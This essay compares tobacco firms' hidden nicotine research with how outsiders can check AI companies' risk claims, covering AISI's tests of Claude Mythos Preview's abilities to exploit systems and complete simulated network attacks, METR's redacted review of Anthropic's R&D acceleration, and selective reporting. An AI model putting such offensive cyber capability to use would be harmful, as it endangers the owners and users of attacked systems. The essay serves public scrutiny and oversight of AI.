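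Much of what tobacco companies knew early on about cancer came from published research. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed that research for the company and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The public could find the same evidence in libraries but could not see his opinion of it.

### What only Philip Morris knew

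Nicotine was different. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking classed its use as a habit, not an addiction, and the office did not conclude that nicotine was addictive until 1988. Some people in the industry had reached that conclusion much earlier. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private 1963 memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

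In 1980 Philip Morris hired a psychologist, Victor DeNoble, to study how nicotine affects the brain and to look for a substitute that would be less harmful to the heart. He and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. Researchers use this test to judge whether a drug is likely to be abused, since animals will also work for cocaine and heroin. The result did not prove that people become addicted, but a cigarette company had reason not to want it published. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted DeNoble's paper in 1983. Philip Morris made him withdraw it and closed his laboratory the following year.

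DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement, so the public heard nothing from him for a decade. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Two weeks later, after Philip Morris had released him from the agreement, DeNoble told the same subcommittee about his experiments on rats.

Other scientists could run the same kind of experiment. William Corrigall and Kathleen Coen published a similar result in the same journal in 1989, so Philip Morris had kept the finding back for about six years and could not have hidden it forever. But no experiment could have shown an outsider that the company already had the result. On that point the public had only the companies' word, so the companies' motives mattered much more there than they did for cancer. In 1994, a tobacco executive who knew that nicotine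 was addictive would probably still have denied it, so listeners should have given the denials almost no weight. That would only have returned them to what they thought before they heard the denials. They could not work out what the experiment had found from the executives' motive, or from the silence of a laboratory they had never heard of.

Courts eventually forced the companies to hand over their files. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial in *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the leading American cigarette companies had deceived the public for half a century. She found that they had lied about the diseases smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine, "light" cigarettes and passive smoking, and had suppressed research. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. People already knew by then, without the files, that cigarettes cause cancer, but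 Kessler needed them to establish what the companies had known when they denied it.

### Which AI claims outsiders can check

Published arguments are the easiest claims about AI to check. Nobody can yet test their forecasts, such as that researchers will not learn to control advanced AI in time, but no company is keeping the answers secret.

Experiments on models that anyone can download are nearly as open, though they take skill and money to repeat. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do on their own. Three evaluations listed on METR's *Featured Research* page are labelled "no company involvement", and all three are of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR worked with the developers on every listed evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

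Outsiders can also look for trends across many models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A critic who doubts this can fit his own curves, but not for the models that companies keep to themselves, which are often the ones that frighten insiders most.

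### A restricted model

Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general release. The main concern was its skill at breaking into computer systems. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments thought they needed independent verification, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access. The institute's task was to find out whether the model was a real advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

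AISI described its tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the simpler ones, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

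This was good evidence that Anthropic had not invented the model's abilities to impress investors. AISI had tested models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors. As a government institute that studies AI risks, AISI may gain importance if AI is risky, but it also reported where the model had failed. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network on the way. The simulations also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The evaluation therefore does not prove that Mythos Preview could have broken into a bank.

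Even a sound check can go out of date quickly. The following month AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could easily be luck, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the company network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so by then the ability AISI had found in April was no longer limited to one company's model.

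### Anthropic's measurements of itself

The claims most relevant to a sudden catastrophe are even harder to check. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. The best evidence of whether this is happening is in the companies' own records.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured its own work, so it needed no access or money from outsiders, and it acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. The figure depends heavily on how the company defines "leads" and divides up the research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks in a month, and Claude leads 26 that would each take a person one hour while people lead 74 that each take ten hours. Claude then leads 26% of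 the tasks but only about 3% of the work measured in hours. Readers who cannot see the tasks may reasonably trust the company to have chosen a sensible measure, but they are relying on its testimony.

Careful reasoning by outsiders does not remove this dependence. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and concluded from all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Readers can check his models and argue about his assumptions. The eightfold increase, however, is Anthropic's own number, and if it is wrong the rest of the calculation will be wrong too. (Kwa noted that Claude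 had checked his mathematics but that no second human had.)

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They saw test results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

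METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Its main published measurement was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its computing power faster than before, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

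Anthropic invited METR and controlled what it could see. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for such work and relies on donations. AI companies do give it access to models and free tokens (the units of text they use to set charges), which it used at Anthropic mostly to analyse data. METR also has interests of its own. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and donors may be more generous if AI looks dangerous. But it also has a reason not to embarrass AI companies, because it needs them to keep letting it in.

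There are some reasons to trust METR. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one just because they were looking for it. METR was also cautious about the most dramatic evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and a company does not speed up as much as each person in it. METR was sceptical even of a separate survey of its own, in which 349 technical workers said that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times.

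But METR relied on Anthropic for nearly all of its data, and two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing it. So METR's work was not a fully independent check, meaning a test by people who neither share the speaker's interest nor rely on the speaker's word. The estimate also varies with the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included scores that outsiders can't check, from newer models Anthropic had not released.

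Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. The redacted pages are not evidence of danger beyond the conclusion METR drew from them.

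| Check | What it covered | Who granted access | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doll and Hill, 1950 | Smoking habits of 1,418 hospital patients | The hospitals | The Medical Research Council |
| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen models | Abilities of models anyone can download | Nobody had to | METR, from donations |
| AISI on Mythos Preview | Simulated attacks on weakly defended systems | Anthropic | The British government funds AISI, which does not say who covered the computing |
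| Anthropic's 26% | How much of its own research Claude leads | No outsider took part | Anthropic |
| METR on Anthropic's pace | Internal scores, computing power, staffing and interviews | Anthropic, which could redact the result | METR, from donations, with free tokens from Anthropic |

### What a warner would hide

A company that denies a danger has reason to hide evidence of it. Philip Morris, for example, had no reason to suppress a study in which rats ignored nicotine, since such a result would have suggested that nicotine was not addictive. The public evidence will therefore tend to understate the danger, and any later leaks will probably make the danger look worse.

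A company that warns of a danger could hide evidence for or against it, depending on the company's main interest. If it seeks investors, it will want to leave out weak results, such as tests its model failed, projects that Claude led into a dead end, and long runs in which an agent did nothing alarming. If it fears lawsuits or new restrictions, it will want to leave out incidents.

Suppose that a dangerous model misbehaves in 40% of tests and a safe one in 10%. A company runs 20 tests of a new model, and it misbehaves in 5 of them. Readers who start by thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and who take whatever the company publishes for the full record, will end up with very different opinions:

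| What the company publishes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tests | 2.3 | 21% |
| Only the 5 with misbehaviour | 1,024 | 99% |
| The 15 without misbehaviour and 1 of the 5 | 0.009 | 0.1% |

The company has not falsified any tests. Readers who know that there were 20 tests, and which kind of result the company would rather hide, can work out roughly what is missing. They could assume they knew which kind a tobacco company would hide, but they often can't assume this about an AI company, so suspicion alone doesn't tell them whether to raise or lower their estimate.

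Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a small example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published version with the private one that METR read. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its researchers considerably faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

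If Anthropic had wanted above all to impress investors with its speed, it would have rounded up. But a speed-up of 2 bore on a threshold in the company's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that sets itself a threshold has a motive to report that it has not crossed it. The omission may also have been innocent, since the public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess and mainly left out how unsure the company was. Either way, the omission made the situation look calmer than it was, and within weeks the company's chief executive was warning the world about this kind of acceleration.

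AI companies have also disclosed some incidents long after they happened. A company may not know that something has gone wrong, so delay doesn't prove concealment. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions a gap in one safeguard that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to reveal. He said the company's report left him somewhat more positive overall, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders cannot check.

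### How far the contrast holds

The contrast with tobacco holds best for the general argument that AI could be catastrophic. People who have never worked for an AI company have made that argument, and critics can dispute it without a company's permission. The contrast holds less fully for how AI companies treat outside reviewers. DeNoble could not tell anyone that his paper existed. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know that something was withheld.

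Outsiders cannot check the figures on how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Only a few people inside a company know them, and the company decides what to publish, so outsiders have to judge its honesty, as they did with nicotine. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the danger is real, though it is also very convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. No tobacco company could have offered that reason, because reading DeNoble's paper would not have helped anyone make cigarettes deadlier.

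McCandlish added that Anthropic had begun the process with METR "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". The company therefore chose to be examined when it expected the examiners to confirm what it had been saying. The finding could still be true, but readers would learn more from yearly reviews held regardless of what the company expected.

The danger from cigarettes was also easier to observe than the danger from AI. Doll and Hill could count patients because smoking had already made people ill. AI has not caused an extinction, so forecasters rely heavily on signs such as the pace of research, which companies keep private. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timeline forward by five months and named METR's report as its biggest new piece of evidence. When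 Anthropic, METR and the forecasters raise the same alarm, they are relying largely on one set of internal records that outsiders cannot read, so a listener may mistake them for three independent sources.

The tobacco companies' records became public because courts had the power to demand them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to use a similar power and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could read the unredacted report in private, which would partly address McCandlish's worry about helping rivals. Its members would still need experts to interpret the evidence, but they could choose ones Anthropic had not invited.
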